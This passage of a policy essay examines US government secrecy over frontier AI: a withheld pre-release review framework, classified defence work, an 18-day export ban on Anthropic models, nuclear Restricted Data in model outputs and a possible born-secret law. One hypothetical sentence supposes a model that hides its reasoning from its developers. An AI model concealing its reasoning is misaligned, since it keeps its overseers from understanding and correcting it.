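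The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. For example, a laboratory that has trained a model unusually good at finding flaws in banking software can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the laboratory can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as banks that need to repair their systems. Officials also help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

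There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on published questions and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. But the order doesn't state the threshold either, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A laboratory could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why. The test concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside it.

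The government produces the test results, so it can classify them under the ordinary rules, but that does not let it classify the laboratory's own tests of the same model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that officials may ask participating companies more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that hackers may target the information the government collects.

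### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) did report one term, that the framework does not restrict open models that developers have already released.

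Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the White House's AI pre-release review framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to release it. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's list of them.

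| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling laboratories which partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

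The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the three classification levels, since Secret requires serious damage and Top Secret requires exceptionally grave damage. If the framework is classified, only people with clearances may read it, which is odd because companies are supposed to follow its rules voluntarily.

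The refusal to release the 28 messages combines state and corporate secrecy. One reason the government gave for not telling the public who receives a powerful model first was that it had drawn the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had given it.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in early November. The White House has been more open about its separate accord with AI companies. After a meeting on December 3, it announced deadlines for the companies to hire auditors and set minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

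Critics object most to the lack of a public legal basis. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority was the draft order, which it withheld. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, feared that the government could use its influence over trusted partners against companies it dislikes.

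Tech Policy Press proposes a compromise in which the tests stay classified but the government publishes a rough measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would answer the critics' complaint about coverage with little risk to security. Publishing the legal authority for the reviews seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### What government testers disclose

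Before the order, the main government tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Its access to unreleased American models depends on agreements with their developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public reports on the center's tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

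The order made the NSA responsible for deciding which models are covered and gave the institute only a consulting role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. The UK AI Security Institute published some of its findings on Astra, so at least some results from testing an unreleased model can be made public.

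### Help with vetting and classified contracts

On June 5 Trump signed a second directive, on military and intelligence use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" by early September. The public cannot know whether the annex places any duties on laboratories.

Under the public text, defense and intelligence officials were to develop partnerships by early October with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI from theft and distillation. Officials could help these companies vet staff and secure data centers, share intelligence on threats, and stage mock attacks.

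An offer of help with vetting is much weaker than a clearance requirement. A weapons contractor cannot give an uncleared engineer classified drawings, but a laboratory can refuse the government's help or hire someone officials distrust. The memorandum does not create an inspection scheme like the one for classified contractors or require agencies to name the companies that accept help.

The government has more control when it pays for the work. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though the dollar amounts don't show how much of the work is classified. The White House memorandum also called for high-security computing centers and for agencies to share data and models across separate secure networks.

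Suppose a laboratory trains a copy of its commercial model on secret satellite images. The government can classify the new weights, because the laboratory made them for the government, while the original weights remain the company's trade secret. Employees on the project need clearances and cannot describe it to uncleared colleagues. If they discover that the model hides its reasoning, they may have to get the government's permission before warning the people who work on the commercial version, which could have the same fault.

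The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure companies. The memorandum told officials to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Tom's Hardware, the label bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued to overturn it.

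### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Greenberg Traurig explains that the ban covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Companies that sell a model over the internet rarely check their users' nationality. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

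Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. He also lifted the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after they began. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems, according to DW.

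The ban on staff inside the country relied on the concept of a deemed export, a release of controlled technology to a foreign national that legally counts as an export to that person's country. An engineer in San Francisco may need an export license to show controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa, even if the code never leaves the building. She could show it without a license to an American colleague who has no clearance and, under the ordinary rules, to an Indian colleague with permanent residence in the United States.

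Deemed-export rules can keep unclassified information from part of a company's staff. Officials need not show that the government owns or controls the information, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for one count under section 793 of the Espionage Act. But the rules generally do not cover published information, so a company can often remove its own technology from the rules' scope by publishing it, whereas a person with a clearance cannot declassify information by publishing it.

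Nationality is also a crude test of loyalty. Two of the Los Alamos spies, Hall and Greenglass, were American citizens, so a deemed-export rule would not have stopped them. A background investigation at least examines the individual, though it failed to expose Fuchs.

The legal basis for the June order was open to doubt. The Commerce Department had earlier advised cloud companies that letting a customer use software remotely was not in itself an export. A foreign customer who types questions into Fable 5 never receives its weights. Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the order, so no court decided whether the department had exceeded its authority.

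The episode also showed that the clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 gives companies little protection. Under that clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but the department keeps its existing export powers. The government demanded a license ten days after Trump signed the order. Brennan Center (2026) thought the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. What happened to Anthropic gives other laboratories a strong reason to volunteer for review.

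### When a model describes a bomb

The government already has one power over AI that does not depend on contracts, exports or patent applications. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. The definition does not require a human author, so it would seem to cover a model's output if the model derived an undisclosed feature of a warhead. It could apply even if the model had combined only public facts, since the judge in the *Progressive* case applied it to an article in which Morland had done the same.

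It is less clear who would break the law. The serious offences require a person to communicate the data with intent to cause harm or reason to expect it. A company that knew its model gave such answers and kept selling it would be at greater legal risk than one that did not know. A user who received such an answer might not recognise it as secret, and posting it online to ask would increase their own legal risk.

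An uncleared laboratory cannot properly check whether its model produces Restricted Data, because it lacks the classified information needed to judge the model's answers. Anthropic has addressed part of this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and said it was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. Officials can help build such a filter without giving the company's engineers a warhead design.

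If a model can produce Restricted Data, the government might argue that its weights contain the data. Every uncleared engineer with access to the weights would then have access to nuclear secrets, and the company would be storing those secrets on unapproved computers. Officials would have to shut the model down or grant security clearances to much of the company's staff. Both steps are so drastic that the government would probably prefer to have the company filter the model's answers.

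### A born-secret rule for AI

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover cyberattacks, biological weapons or the methods used to train AI models, and secrecy orders require a patent application. To make private AI research secret from the start, Congress would need to pass a new law. Arnold's proposed rules for the most dangerous models come close to imposing such secrecy.

The law would face a First Amendment challenge because it would forbid researchers to publish their own work. The nearest precedent is a case from the 1990s, when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the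 government relaxed its rules and the court never decided it.

Courts might treat model weights differently from a training method. A paper on how to train a model expresses ideas, while a file of weights is mostly useful for running the model, and nobody can learn much by reading it. A law passed by Congress would also be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required officials to decide quickly and justify each ban before a judge. The Supreme Court required such safeguards for film censorship in 1965. A rule that automatically made every method secret would include no prompt decision by officials and no review by a judge.

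The practical objections are at least as serious. When Congress passed the nuclear law in 1946, the government already ran almost all the research, and the law also gave it ownership of the plants and the bomb materials. AI research, by contrast, belongs mostly to private companies. Chinese laboratories also publish some of their methods, so an American law could forbid an engineer in the United States to explain a technique that is already public.

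Congress could exempt published methods, but it would still have to define which unpublished ones to restrict. A rule limited to large experiments would miss many discoveries, while a broader one could cover mathematics also used in medicine or weather forecasting.

A law that covered only the weights of the most dangerous models would avoid much of this. It would mostly bind the company's staff and anyone who stole or received a copy. Customers could keep using the model, because its answers do not reveal the weights. However, the engineers and data-center technicians who handle the weights would need clearances, which normally require citizenship. The Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign staff return to Mythos 5 after two weeks, which suggests even a government worried about the model did not want the company to manage without them for long.
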